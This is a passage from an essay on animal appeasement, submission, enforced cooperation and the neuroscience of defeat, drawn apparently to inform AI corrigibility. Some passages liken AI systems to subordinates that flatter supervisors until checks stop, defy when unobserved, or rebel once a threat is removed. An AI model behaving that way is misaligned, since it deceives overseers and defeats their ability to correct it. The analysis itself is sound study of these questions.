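It is less certain whether the signal causes the peace. Monkeys that already get on may feel safe enough to signal calmly. The fighting figures are also biased, because only pairs that have had a conflict can be in the conflict-only category. This bias does not affect the grooming figures in the same way. Flack later wrote that the analyses point to a causal effect, but the original study recommended following newly formed groups to see whether relations improve after the first signal.

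Flack and de Waal reject the idea that each peaceful display is a plea to be left alone. A monkey trying to prevent trouble should display at nearly every approach, but these monkeys displayed about once every six hours and had at least ten times as many friendly encounters. If the display does reduce aggression, it probably does so by settling the relationship, which is a slower kind of appeasement than Lorenz had in mind.

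### The same face on a dominant animal

The meaning of bared teeth varies even between closely related monkeys. *Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques* (Duboscq, Micheletta and colleagues, 2013) reports on 2,480 hours of observation of 36 females in two groups on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Hierarchies in this species are milder, and victims retaliate after about a quarter of attacks. For the typical female, only about a tenth of silent bared-teeth displays came with aggression, and around half came with friendly behaviour such as grooming. Females were as likely to direct the display down the hierarchy as up it. Duboscq and colleagues concluded that the display did not signal submission. The macaques could still appease one another, and they answered about one aggressive act in ten with a friendly gesture.

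One proposed explanation, the power asymmetry hypothesis, is that misunderstandings are dangerous in a strict hierarchy. When dominants bite hard, both sides benefit from a signal that has a single meaning and always goes from subordinate to dominant. The same expression can serve as a greeting, an invitation or a reassurance where the risks are lower.

For *The Association Between the Bared-Teeth Display and Social Dominance in Captive Chimpanzees* (2022), Kim, Vlaeyen and colleagues filmed eight chimpanzees at the Amsterdam zoo and counted 337 displays. In aggressive encounters the chimpanzees directed the display more at dominants, which suggests appeasement. In friendly encounters they directed it more at subordinates, as if to reassure them that no attack was coming. The display was also more common at feeding time, when the animals were irritable, even after the analysis controlled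 for what else they were doing. But three of the eight gave about 80% of the displays and the alpha male gave none, so other groups may differ. Kim and colleagues did not analyse how the receivers responded, and they inferred the display's purpose from when the chimpanzees used it.

A stronger animal that bares its teeth to calm a weaker one has not deferred to it. Someone who identified deference by a submissive face would mistake the stronger animal for the one deferring.

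### Measuring the receiver

To show that a display appeases, a researcher has to measure the other animal's aggression afterwards, and few studies do. Silva and colleagues kept 26 cichlid fish of the species *Geophagus iporangensis* alone for three weeks. Half had to swim through a frame of soft silicone bristles to reach their food, and the other half through a bare frame. Earlier work had found that such touch makes Nile tilapia less aggressive, and the researchers wanted to know whether it also makes subordinates more appeasing. They put each fish in the tank of a slightly larger one that was used to winning, and noted which of nine submissive behaviours the smaller fish showed, checking every 15 seconds for half an hour.

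The two groups did not differ significantly in submissive behaviour over the whole half hour. It increased during the encounter only in the fish that had felt the bristles, and they showed more of it than the others only in the last five minutes. Silva and colleagues did not record how aggressive the dominant fish were, so the late rise might have calmed the dominants or might have been a reaction to harder attacks. They also counted fleeing as appeasement because they assumed that it makes further attack less likely, which is the effect that needs testing.

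They cite better evidence from another cichlid, the daffodil cichlid of Lake Tanganyika, whose subordinates also appease dominants by helping to raise the dominants' young. When an attacked subordinate tilted its head upwards, its attacker took longer to become aggressive again. The display had a modest effect on the receiver, delaying further aggression rather than causing the paralysis that Lorenz described.

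### What the subordinate keeps

A display can make a dominant animal less aggressive without changing what the subordinate wants. The beaten wolf that Lorenz described was waiting for a chance to escape. Flack describes the macaques' peaceful display as something like a contract to yield in future, but the subordinate keeps to it only while it sees a large gap in fighting ability. Some fighting continues, and a subordinate that wins often enough first stops signalling and much later changes places with the dominant. The subordinate yields because it has learned who would win, and nothing in these studies suggests that it wants the food or the rank any less.

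Appeasement is thus a way for a subordinate to influence an animal that might punish it. Corrigibility requires almost the reverse, since the overseer must be able to change the system and the system must not manipulate the overseer. An AI that flattered its supervisors until they stopped checking its work would be appeasing them effectively without changing any of its goals. A drive to appease could even make a system harder to correct, because the system could satisfy that drive by placating its supervisor without fixing the problem.

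### When the victim's distress stops the attacker

The animal that receives the display may be a more useful model for a designer than the one that makes it. In Lorenz's scene, the stronger animal stops at a signal from a weaker one that could not have forced it to. If humans have a similar reaction, it would be an inborn check on the strong that works even when the weak cannot fight back.

The psychologist James Blair proposed such a reaction in 1995, drawing on ethologists' accounts of submission in animals, and called it the violence inhibition mechanism. In his theory, a sad face or the sight or sound of crying triggers an inborn tendency to withdraw, which interrupts the attack. A child who hits another sees her cry, feels discomfort and stops. After this has happened several times, the thought of hitting is enough to cause the discomfort, so the child may hold back before anybody cries,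 even when no adult is there to punish him. The inborn part responds only to a simple cue, and experience connects it to a concept such as hurting someone, much as in Byrnes's account of the brain.

Blair suggested that the mechanism is weak in psychopaths, who can injure people without remorse. In 1997 he and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 others while measuring their skin's sweat response. The psychopaths reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. This supports the idea that psychopaths are insensitive to suffering in particular. It does not show that distress stops violence, because the experiment involved no attacks.

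In his other main test, Blair expected psychopaths to treat harmful acts, such as hitting, as mere breaches of convention, like talking in class. The psychopaths he interviewed did fail to distinguish the two, but they rated both as seriously wrong. He suspected that they were trying to impress their interviewers. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl later removed that incentive by telling 109 offenders how many of the acts on a list were merely conventional offences. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders identified those acts.

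People who see someone in distress often move closer to help, whereas Blair's proposed reflex should make them withdraw. In experiments that Marsh, Ambady and Kleck published in 2005, frightened faces made approach movements easier, and angry faces made avoidance movements easier. Robert Baron found in the 1970s that signs of a victim's pain usually led people to give milder electric shocks, but could have the opposite effect on people the victim had provoked. In his later work, Blair put less weight on automatic inhibition and more on learning, in which other people's distress acts as a punishment that teaches a child which actions to avoid.

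Lorenz did not think the human inhibition against killing someone who submits was strong. Homer's warriors often killed men who had thrown down their shields and knelt, and Lorenz called them less soft-hearted than the wolves of Whipsnade. He also thought that weapons had weakened this inhibition, because a person who kills from a distance does not see the victim's face.

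## What keeps subordinates compliant, and when do they stop?

Subordinate daffodil cichlids (*Neolamprologus pulcher*) delay attacks by tilting their heads upwards. The species lives among rocks on the bed of Lake Tanganyika, where a fish without a shelter is unlikely to survive. A group has one breeding pair and up to about 25 smaller helpers, which clean and fan the breeders' eggs, carry sand out of the shelters and chase away intruders. Many helpers are unrelated to the young they look after, so kinship cannot explain all of this work. Biologists have proposed an explanation called pay-to-stay, in which breeders let a helper live on their safe territory in return for work and submission, and attack or evict it if it provides too little.

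### The price of a place

*The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) analyses arrangements between breeders and helpers as bargains limited by what each side could get elsewhere. Suppose a helper that does no work can expect 10 units of offspring if it stays in the group and 2 if it leaves. It gains by staying as long as working reduces its expected offspring by less than 8 units. Suppose also that its presence reduces the breeders' expected offspring by 3 units, because it eats their food and may breed on their territory. They gain by keeping it only if its work adds more than 3 units. If each unit the helper gives up by working adds one unit for the breeders, both sides gain from any amount of work between 3 and 8 units.

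Breeders that can punish a helper can push its work towards 8 units, but if they ask for more and it leaves, they lose all of its labour. If a safe vacancy nearby raises the value of leaving to 8, the helper will do at most 2 units of work, and the bargain collapses. This calculation holds whether or not the helper cares what the breeders want.

Helpers work less when they have somewhere else to go. *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders* (Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky, 2023) recounts an earlier experiment in which large helpers dug less for their group once they could breed safely elsewhere. Wild helpers also put less effort into defence shortly before they leave.

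Danger makes helpers work harder. Heg and Taborsky (2010), in *Helper Response to Experimentally Manipulated Predation Risk in the Cooperatively Breeding Cichlid*, put large cages around wild groups and released a predatory fish inside some of them. When a predator was present, medium-sized and large helpers ate less but put more effort into defending the territory. They also dug more when the researchers covered the breeding shelter with sand. Defence is more useful when a predator is nearby, so the digging is better evidence that helpers work harder when leaving is riskier.

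### Punishing idleness

In an early field experiment, researchers removed helpers for four to six hours. When the helpers returned, the breeders attacked or evicted them, and those allowed back worked harder afterwards. But the helpers may have lost their place in the hierarchy while they were away, so the breeders could have attacked them over rank rather than for missing work.

In *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, Naef and Taborsky (2020) kept the helper in view and blocked one task at a time. They used 24 groups, each with a breeding pair and one helper. They filled most of the breeding shelter with sand and placed an egg-eating fish nearby, so the group had to both dig and defend. For 12 minutes, a clear partition separated the helper from the breeders. In some trials a transparent plate kept the helper out of the shelter,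 and in others an opaque screen hid the intruder from the helper. The researchers then removed the barriers and filmed for another 12 minutes.

After barriers had kept a helper from digging, the breeders were about 50% more aggressive towards it in the first six minutes. Over the full 12 minutes, the increase was about 30%, just short of statistical significance. The barriers had no effect when there was no sand to clear and no intruder to chase, so the breeders were apparently reacting to the missing work. The punished helpers made about 50% more submissive displays rather than digging more, perhaps because the attacks kept them away from the shelter.

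Blocking defence had a different result. The breeders did not punish the helper, but once the helper could see the intruder, it attacked about 50% more often. The tank held no eggs for the intruder to eat, so the breeders may have had little use for this help. The helper might have been appeasing them in advance, or had its own reasons to chase the intruder.

These results left open whether punishment makes helpers work. Zöttl and colleagues tested this by controlling the breeders' behavior as well as the helper's. In 17 groups with fresh eggs, they covered the breeding shelter with a mesh that only the small helper could pass through. For half an hour they either left this mesh in place or replaced it with a finer one that kept the helper out too. Then they let the helper back in for 20 minutes, with the breeders either free to attack it or shut inside clear plastic cylinders. Each group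 went through all four combinations.

While the helper was shut out, male breeders rammed or bit it nearly three times as often as when it could work, and females nearly twice as often. The helper quivered its tail, a submissive display, about two-thirds more. Once it could reach the eggs again, it compensated by fanning them more, but only if the breeders were free to attack. Fanning is tiring because the fish has to swim hard to stay in one spot. Cleaning the eggs takes less energy, and helpers did more of it after being idle even when the breeders were confined.

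The confined breeders could still see the helper, so being watched was not enough to produce the extra fanning; the breeders also had to be able to attack. Helpers kept caring for the eggs while the breeders were confined, and stopped only the demanding extra fanning they did to catch up. Some of their work therefore does not depend on immediate enforcement, although the confinement was brief and a helper might have had reason to expect the breeders back.

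### Keeping track of many helpers

Breeders can punish idleness only if they notice it. *Group-size-dependent punishment of idle subordinates in a cooperative breeder* (Fischer, Zoettl and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment that forced some helpers to be idle in groups of different sizes. Afterwards, helpers in small groups increased their work more than helpers in large groups did, although they received less aggression. Breeders in small groups were also more likely to evict a helper that had been temporarily removed. Fischer and colleagues suggest that breeders in large groups cannot keep track of what every helper does. If they are right, the threat of eviction weakens as the number of subordinates grows, even though each subordinate is no stronger.

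Group size also affects what a subordinate does when attacked. In *Submissive behaviour is affected by group size in a social fish*, Hirons-Major, Ruberto and colleagues (2024) observed 12 laboratory groups with two subordinates and 14 with four to six. As the researchers had predicted, subordinates fled less in the larger groups, 0.33 times per aggressive act compared with 0.95 in the smaller ones. The researchers had also expected more submissive signals in the larger groups, but the rate was about the same. Subordinates in the larger groups dug about twice as often as those in the smaller ones.

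Helpers dug more in larger groups. Hirons-Major and colleagues suggest that this is because a large group is more worth staying in and its helpers are easier to replace. The result fits poorly with the idea that breeders in larger groups lose track of who is working. But the larger laboratory groups had only six to eight fish, so breeders may have been able to monitor them all. The researchers also compared existing groups, so something other than size may explain the difference.

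### Defiance out of sight

A subordinate that obeys from fear of punishment should stop obeying when the dominant cannot see it. In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues tested this by having a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food from opposite sides of a room. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinate had a slight head start, so it had to choose before it could react to the dominant's movements. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. This preference disappeared when the barriers were transparent, so the subordinates weren't just drawn to food beside a barrier.

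In a second set of experiments, published in 2001, Hare, Call and Michael Tomasello varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Subordinates were more willing to take a piece of food if the dominant had not watched a person hide it, or if the researchers had replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli failed in 2002 to replicate the finding that subordinate chimpanzees prefer food hidden from a dominant, and they doubted that chimpanzees understand what others see. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference again in 2007 with the pieces of food farther apart, and argued that competition in the failed replication had been too intense for the choice to matter. Whether the subordinate understands what the dominant knows or has learned a rule about barriers matters little for deference. Either way, the subordinate wants the food throughout, and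 goes for it when the dominant is unlikely to contest it.

Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, also hide behaviour that another animal might punish. A leader male tries to keep the females of his unit to himself, but some of them mate with other males. In 2013 Aliza le Roux and colleagues reported that these pairs tended to mate when the leader was some distance away, and that they called less than geladas usually do when mating. Leaders that found out sometimes attacked the offenders. Distance and quiet made the leader less likely to detect the mating, though his rank and strength were unchanged. The monkeys may not have understood this, since a few attacks after noisy matings might have taught them to keep quiet.

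### When the dominant goes

*Astatotilapia burtoni*, another cichlid from Lake Tanganyika, shows how quickly submission can end. Dominant males are brightly coloured and defend territories, where they court females. Subordinate males are drab, own no territory and rarely breed. In 2005 Sabrina Burmeister, Erich Jarvis and Russell Fernald reported that after they removed the dominant male from a tank in the dark, a subordinate male took on bright colours and began to threaten other fish and court females within minutes of the lights coming on.

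The subordinate had lost a superior who made it harder to hold a territory, but it had not grown or won a fight overnight. Its earlier restraint was therefore a response to the conditions at the time, and it had been able to behave as a dominant throughout. Removing a dominant can also lead to an orderly succession rather than a scramble. When the breeding female of a clownfish group dies, her mate changes sex and replaces her, and the largest non-breeder becomes the breeding male.

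### Outnumbering the dominant

A subordinate with an ally can challenge a dominant without waiting for it to disappear. Frans de Waal followed a series of takeovers among the chimpanzees of Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands in the 1970s. The oldest male, Yeroen, held the top rank with the support of many females. Another male, Luit, challenged him for weeks, while a younger male, Nikkie, attacked the females who took Yeroen's side. After Luit won, Yeroen allied himself with Nikkie and together they displaced Luit, which, in de Waal's account, neither could have done alone.

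When that alliance broke down in 1980, Luit regained the top rank. Some weeks later Yeroen and Nikkie attacked him in the night quarters, and he died of his injuries. In both defeats, Luit faced more males than before, though he had not become weaker. Having more males on the challengers' side can make a fight worthwhile for them.

Wild chimpanzees make similar alliances. In the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania, Toshisada Nishida observed an ageing third-ranking male who repeatedly switched his support between the two males above him, and the top rank passed between them as he did. A dominant chimpanzee may therefore depend on a subordinate's cooperation, which the subordinate can withdraw without becoming stronger.

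### Why some hierarchies stay quiet for years

Many hierarchies are more peaceful than we would expect if subordinates rebelled whenever conditions allowed. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* reports that *N. pulcher* groups typically last more than a year, and large ones several years. Branconi, Barbasch and colleagues (2020) studied an even more peaceful case, the clownfish *Amphiprion percula* of Papua New Guinea, in *Ecological and social constraints combine to promote evolution of non-breeding strategies*. A breeding pair and up to four non-breeders share a sea anemone, whose tentacles protect them from predators. The non-breeders may wait for years without fighting.

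Habit is one possible explanation, since an animal that has yielded or worked for long enough might continue without any present reason. In *Task allocation in a cooperative breeder reflects current needs, not early-life experience*, Ferreira and Taborsky (2025) reared young *N. pulcher* for five months in groups that repeatedly faced a need for digging, defence or both. They later placed 30 of these fish in new groups as helpers. The early experience had no detectable effect on how the fish divided their work, which followed the current need. This is only weak evidence against habit, because there were just ten fish per treatment, and Ferreira and Taborsky did not measure how much the young fish had worked, so some may never have formed a habit.

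Relatedness might also reduce conflict, since a helper that raises its parents' young is spreading some of its own genes. García-Ruiz and Taborsky (2024), in *Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations*, repeated the brood-care test in 42 groups. In about half of them, the helper was the breeders' own offspring. Breeders attacked idle helpers less if they were related, and related helpers made fewer submissive displays and did less to make up for lost work. But even related helpers increased their egg care only when the breeders could reach them, so kinship reduces the coercion but doesn't replace it.

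Kin selection cannot explain why subordinate clownfish help, because their larvae drift away on the current and group members are no more closely related to each other than to other clownfish in the population. In *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection*, Gaffney, Bartlett and Rueger (2026) studied wild groups of three species. They confined each group's highest-ranking non-breeder in a clear box for about 25 minutes, so that it could not tend or defend the anemone.

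In *A. perideraion*, aggression towards the released fish was about 78% above normal. In *A. percula* it roughly doubled, but only for subordinates close in size to the fish above them. It did not clearly increase in *A. clarkii*, whose members move between anemones more easily. Released *A. clarkii* tended the anemone more instead, though there were only six groups. The box prevented every activity, including submissive contact, so the dominants may have been reacting to a disrupted relationship as well as to idleness. Naef and Taborsky had designed their experiment to avoid this weakness.

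A clownfish has a better reason to wait, because it may inherit a breeding position. Branconi and colleagues offered the third-ranking fish in each of 32 groups a second anemone half a metre from home, either empty or occupied by a breeding male. Only one fish moved. When the researchers carried the fish to the second anemone, 22 of the 32 swam back. None returned from five metres away, which suggests that the journey is too dangerous. The fish that swam back across the half metre must have had something worth returning to, perhaps a larger anemone or a place in the queue to breed.

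The chance of inheriting a breeding place explains why a subordinate fish stays in its group, but not why it refrains from attacking the breeder. Branconi and colleagues replaced the third-ranking fish in 16 groups with a stranger. Non-breeders are normally about 80% as long as the fish directly above them. The groups evicted 3 of the 16 strangers below this limit and 12 of the 16 above it. Eight of the 15 evicted fish vanished, probably eaten by predators. The researchers took each eviction as a sign that the newcomer had challenged for a breeding place, but nobody saw the fights, and the residents may have attacked first. In either case, a subordinate that grows too large risks eviction and death.

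Small coral-dwelling gobies seem to respond to the threat of eviction before they are attacked. Cant describes experiments by Marian Wong and colleagues in which dominant gobies tolerated much smaller subordinates but drove out those close to their own size. The largest subordinates were a threat to the dominants and often evicted them instead. In intact groups, subordinates stopped feeding as they approached the size at which eviction became likely. Observers rarely see evictions in nature because subordinates stay small enough to avoid them.

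A latent threat is therefore the best-supported explanation for the peace among these fish, and inheritance strengthens the threat by giving the subordinate more to lose. Because a threat can keep the peace, a long peaceful record is poor evidence that a subordinate is willing to defer. An animal that would rebel as soon as it was safe could have the same record as one with no wish to rebel. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove the threat, as Zöttl and colleagues did when they confined the breeders.

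The threat has to be serious to work. Dominant female banded mongooses drive out subordinates to limit breeding, but they often let them return, and they sometimes evict females that have not bred at all. Cant reports no evidence that subordinates hold back from breeding to avoid eviction. Some animals also share work without punishment. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* found that mothers who nurse their young together did not punish a partner who had left them with the work. It suggests that punishment evolves more easily where one animal clearly dominates another and does not have to fear retaliation.

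## What in the brain makes a loser submit?

A subordinate that yields to a threat without testing it must have some record of who is dangerous, and it can acquire that record through defeat. In the loser effect, an animal that has just lost a contest becomes more likely to lose or avoid the next one. In zebrafish, a single fight is enough to shift the contestants' social status, according to the review *Social creatures*.

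Two defeats in a row don't prove that the first caused the second, because weak animals lose more often anyway. Suppose half the animals in a population are strong and half are weak, a strong animal beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two animals of the same strength are equally likely to win. A weak animal then loses 65% of its fights against random opponents, and a strong one loses 35%. This means 65% of the animals that lose a first fight are weak, and first-fight losers will lose 54.5% of their second fights even if the first defeat had no effect on them. To measure what a defeat does, researchers have to choose which animal loses, for instance by putting a mouse into the cage of a larger and more aggressive one.

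Experiments on defeat also differ in whether they record avoidance, losing or submission. A mouse shows avoidance when it keeps away from another mouse, even if there is nothing to compete for. Losing is an outcome, and a weak or clumsy animal can lose while resisting as hard as it can. Submission means giving way during the conflict. A change in the brain may affect one of these without affecting the others.

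### How a mouse learns whom to avoid

In 2024, Takuya Osakada, Dayu Lin and colleagues at New York University published the most detailed account of what a single defeat changes, in Nature. They exposed male and female mice to an aggressive mouse of the same sex for 10 minutes. Before and after the fight, they let each mouse explore while the aggressor sat in a perforated cup. The mice spent most of their time close to the cup before the defeat and most of it far away afterwards. Social interaction had fallen to 20% of its earlier level 24 hours after one lost fight, according to NYU Langone Health's announcement of the results.

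The researchers traced this avoidance to a small group of cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus, on the underside of the brain. These cells have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in parental care and attraction. Bodemeier Loayza Careaga recounts in *Mapping the Neural Circuit of Social Avoidance* that Lin was originally studying aggression in mothers. She then remembered an old experiment in which the cells active in defeated mice formed much the same pattern as the oxytocin receptors in mothers. Her group worked out a mechanism with four steps.

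1. When two mice first meet, the smell of the other mouse is too weak a stimulus to activate the receptor cells, and neither mouse retreats.

2. During the fight, bites cause pain, and pain makes oxytocin-producing cells next to the receptor cells fire. A pinch with tweezers has the same effect without any opponent.

3. The oxytocin arrives while the receptor cells are already active. In slices of brain tissue, a drug that stimulates the oxytocin receptor made these cells more likely to fire in response to a given input. The researchers infer that oxytocin strengthens the connections that carry the winner's smell.

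4. At the next meeting, the winner's smell is enough to activate the receptor cells, and the loser stays away. The oxytocin cells do not fire this time, so the loser needs no new pain.

Several experiments support this account. When the researchers used light to activate the receptor cells in mice that had never fought, the mice avoided a harmless stranger. When they silenced the cells in defeated mice, the mice began investigating their aggressor again. The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice* reports that mice without the oxytocin receptors did not learn to avoid their aggressor, and neither did normal mice given a receptor-blocking drug during the defeat. The drug made no difference when given after the fight, so oxytocin seems necessary for forming the association but not for keeping it.

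The receptor cells responded to the mouse that had won the fight but not to a different mouse. The mechanism therefore explains well how a loser knows whom to avoid, but it poorly explains the loser effect against strangers, which must also have some other cause.

The losing mice kept away from the winner even though it was inside the cup and could not attack. Their avoidance did not depend on a fresh threat, though they may not have understood that the cup made the winner harmless. Daffodil cichlid helpers, by contrast, stopped their most tiring work when the breeders were shut in cylinders.

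Beaten mice often freeze as well as avoid others, but Lin's group found no link between freezing and the receptor cells, so other parts of the brain must be involved. *Social stress and affiliative touch*, a review of work on repeated defeat, distinguishes susceptible mice, which come to avoid others, from resilient ones, which do not but still show signs of anxiety. Avoidance also does not always depend on the same cells. In California mice, a different species, *Oxytocin neurons in the anterior and posterior paraventricular nucleus have distinct behavioral functions* links avoidance after stress to a separate group of oxytocin neurons.

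### Two competing pathways in zebrafish

Two male zebrafish will bite and dodge for up to 20 minutes, until one gives up and withdraws to the bottom of the tank while the other circles above. In 2016 Ming-Yi Chou, Hitoshi Okamoto and colleagues at the Japanese institute RIKEN reported that the outcome depends partly on the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that mammals also have.

Two pathways run from the upper part of the fish's habenula to the interpeduncular nucleus, a relay station in the midbrain. One starts on the outer side of the habenula and the other nearer the middle. Chou and colleagues bred fish in which one pathway or the other could not transmit signals. *The zebrafish subcortical social brain as a model for studying social behavior disorders* (Geng and Peterson, 2019) summarises their finding that fish with a silenced outer pathway were more likely to lose, and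 fish with a silenced inner pathway were more likely to win. RIKEN (2016) called the outer pathway the winning circuit and the inner one the losing circuit, and said that fish without the winning circuit gave up easily, while fish without the losing circuit did not give up.

Fighting does not seem to be enough to make a fish submit. *Role of Habenula in Social and Reproductive Behaviors in Fish* points out that fish fighting their reflection in a mirror behave only aggressively, because they cannot lose to it. Defeat, however, changes the habenula's connections. Masae Kinoshita and Okamoto let pairs of zebrafish fight and then examined slices of their brains. In the losers, the chemical messenger acetylcholine strengthened transmission from the habenula to the interpeduncular nucleus, a molecular change that probably underlies the switch in behaviour (RIKEN, 2023). This change does not seem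 to be tied to a particular opponent, so it could help explain why a fish that has lost to one rival gives up more easily against another, though the experiment did not test that directly.

Hunger shifts the balance toward winning. *Hunger Potentiates the Habenular Winner Pathway for Social Conflict* (Nakajo, Chou and colleagues, 2020) found that starved zebrafish tended to win their fights, and that their winner pathway was already stronger before the fight began. The cause was orexin, a substance from the hypothalamus that regulates sleep and appetite. It changes the form of a receptor in the pathway so that each signal lasts longer. RIKEN (2020) called this surprising because nobody had previously connected orexin with fighting.

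The hawk-dove model predicts such an effect if winning gives access to food, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. If hunger raises the value of the prize from 20 to 50 in the earlier example, the minimum chance of winning that justifies a challenge falls from 83% to 67%. A fish with a 70% chance of winning should therefore yield when well fed and attack when starving, even though it is no stronger.

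The winner pathway's role during a fight is less clear. Okamoto hypothesizes that it makes a fish attend to its own internal state, while the loser pathway makes the fish attend to the outside world (Medical Xpress, 2023). In earlier work, fish with a silenced winner pathway had trouble with tasks that depended on telling left from right, but could still learn to swim towards a colour.

Islam, Torigoe and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual social interaction*, tested fish with a silenced winner pathway in virtual reality. They held the heads of adult males still, tracked their tail movements and displayed each fish to its opponent as a moving three-dimensional model. To encourage fighting, they gave both fish mild electric shocks, which stopped for two minutes for any fish that bit its virtual opponent. Fish with the silenced pathway swam as fast as normal fish and bit about as often, 7.5 times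 per trial compared with 8.2. But fewer of their approaches ended in a bite, because they were worse at keeping the opponent straight ahead, where both eyes could see it. These fish showed the same weakness in videos of ordinary fights.

These fish may therefore lose real fights partly because they aim badly, and not only because they submit more readily. But the virtual-reality study included only four of them, and it measured attacks rather than surrender. It also covered only the winner pathway, and poor aim would not explain why fish without the loser pathway keep fighting.

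### Who backs out of the tube?

Researchers often measure rank in mice with the tube test. Two mice enter a narrow transparent tube from opposite ends and cannot pass each other, so one has to back out or be pushed out. The test is quick and rarely causes injury, and testing every pair in a group produces a ranking.

Hashimoto, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Heparan sulfate endosulfatases, Sulf1 and Sulf2*, used it to study the mouse equivalent of the zebrafish pathways, which runs from the medial habenula to the interpeduncular nucleus. They bred mice that lacked two enzymes that help growing nerve fibres find their way. In these mutants, some fibres from the habenula strayed into neighbouring regions, and those that reached the interpeduncular nucleus crossed the midline at fewer places than normal.

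Eight mutant males and eight normal males first practised running through a tube 30 centimetres long and 3 centimetres wide. Each mouse then met every other mouse in its batch four times. A mouse lost when all four of its feet were outside the tube, and a contest that lasted two minutes was a draw. Of the 128 contests between a mutant and a normal mouse, only one was a draw. The estimated probability of winning was 0.857 for the mutants and 0.179 for the normal mice. These don't add up to 1 because they come from a statistical model that allows for differences between individual mice.

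The mutants won even though they weighed 24 grams on average and their opponents weighed 33. Hashimoto and colleagues observed that the mutants tended to stand their ground and resist, and they did not appear to push harder. This suggests that they were less ready to give up rather than more aggressive, but it was an impression from watching the contests, not a measurement. Lacking the enzymes also disturbs the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain and the tract that carries movement commands to the spinal cord. A mouse that had trouble walking backwards might win in a tube without being any less submissive.

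More selective experiments make the habenula a likelier explanation. In 2025 work cited by Hashimoto and colleagues, Matsumata and others stopped the medial habenula of male mice from producing acetylcholine. Those mice won more often in the tube test, and activating habenula neurons with light made mice lose more often. These results and the zebrafish results are good evidence that fish and mice have related circuits that promote losing.

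Strength and aggression explain less about which mouse wins the tube test than one might expect. In *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata to the dorsal raphe nucleus*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used light to activate a group of neurons in the midbrains of eight male mice. The mice pushed more, retreated less and rose in rank, and kept their higher ranks for at least four days. Suppressing this group of neurons with a drug lowered the ranks of other mice for about eight hours, and most had regained their rank by the next day.

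Activating the neurons did not make mice grip harder, attack strangers more or push a ball out of a tube faster. The neurons normally became active when a mouse pushed against another mouse but not when it pushed the ball. The tube test therefore seems to measure a mouse's persistence against an opponent more than its strength or aggression. Such persistence is close to the opposite of submission, although a mouse that backs out of the tube may not defer to its opponent in anything else.

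### Raising the rank of a subordinate

Rank depends on the forebrain as well as on the habenula and hypothalamus, which are old parts of the brain. Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how ranks develop among male mice that have never met, in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*. They housed the mice alone, then for about a week placed them in one another's home cages, where the mice could fight over territory. They then ran tube tests for another week and scored them with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one.

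When mice took the tube test before they had fought, their ranks were unstable, and the same pair often produced different winners. The ranks became stable after the territorial encounters. The mice that had avoided and defended themselves most ended up at the bottom, while neither weight nor how much a mouse had attacked predicted its later rank. In these groups, the hierarchy depended more on who gave way than on who attacked. Other researchers have found a link between rank and aggression among males that live together, so this may not hold for every group.

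Nelson and colleagues compared the brains of top-ranked and bottom-ranked mice and found a difference in the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. In top-ranked mice, its neurons fired more readily and received stronger excitatory signals from the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. In lower-ranked mice, these neurons received stronger inhibitory signals from the basal forebrain. The thalamus activates inhibitory cells in part of the cingulate cortex, which quieten the main cells there. Earlier studies had suggested that activity in the cingulate cortex helps animals detect and avoid threats. Top-ranked mice may therefore find their opponents less threatening.

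The researchers then altered the circuit at several points. The effects were temporary and depended on the mouse's existing rank.

| Change to the circuit | Low- or middle-ranked mice | Top-ranked mice |
|---|---|---|
| **Activating the thalamic neurons** | The lowest-ranked did better | No effect |
| **Activating the orbitofrontal input** | The lowest-ranked did better | No effect |
| **Activating the inhibitory input from the basal forebrain** | The second-ranked did worse | No effect |
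| **Activating the inhibitory cells in the cingulate cortex** | The lowest-ranked did better | No effect |
| **Suppressing the inhibitory cells in the cingulate cortex** | No effect on the lowest-ranked | Did worse |

Top-ranked mice had little room to improve, which may be why activation did nothing for them. The lowest-ranked mice did better in the tube without becoming larger or gaining an ally, so weakness alone did not explain their usual retreats. The circuit behaves as if it held an adjustable estimate of the mouse's standing, the kind of quantity a designer might want to hold fixed in an AI.

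Destroying the thalamic region before the mice had met left their hierarchy unstable, though they could still recognise one another. Destroying it after the ranks had formed did not destabilise the hierarchy, so other parts of the brain must be able to preserve a ranking. When a top-ranked mouse beat a third-ranked one, activity in the winner's cortex shifted about seven seconds before they touched, while activity in the loser's cortex changed only on contact.

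A smell could also make a low-ranked mouse more successful. When the researchers dabbed a top-ranked male's urine on the lowest-ranked male, his performance in the tube temporarily improved in 66% of trials. The smell may have emboldened him, or his opponents may have deferred to the smell of a dominant male even though he was low-ranked. Urine from a low-ranked male did not worsen a top-ranked male's performance. The improvement did not occur in groups with damage to the thalamic region, which suggests that the same circuit processes the cue.

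### When defeat makes an animal more aggressive

Defeat can make an animal more aggressive instead of meeker. Mojahed, Adjei and colleagues (2024), in *Acute social defeat during adolescence promotes long-lasting aggression*, kept young male mice alone for four weeks. Some then spent 10 minutes in the cage of a larger, aggressive male, and the others spent 10 minutes in an empty cage. A week later, each mouse met an unfamiliar male only three to four weeks old. The defeated mice spent more time attacking it, and bit and chased it more, but they sniffed and investigated it as much as the others did.

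This increase depended on the medial amygdala, a region involved in social behaviour and aggression. When the researchers used a drug to quieten its excitatory neurons during the defeat, the mice were less aggressive a week later, but their other social behaviour did not change.

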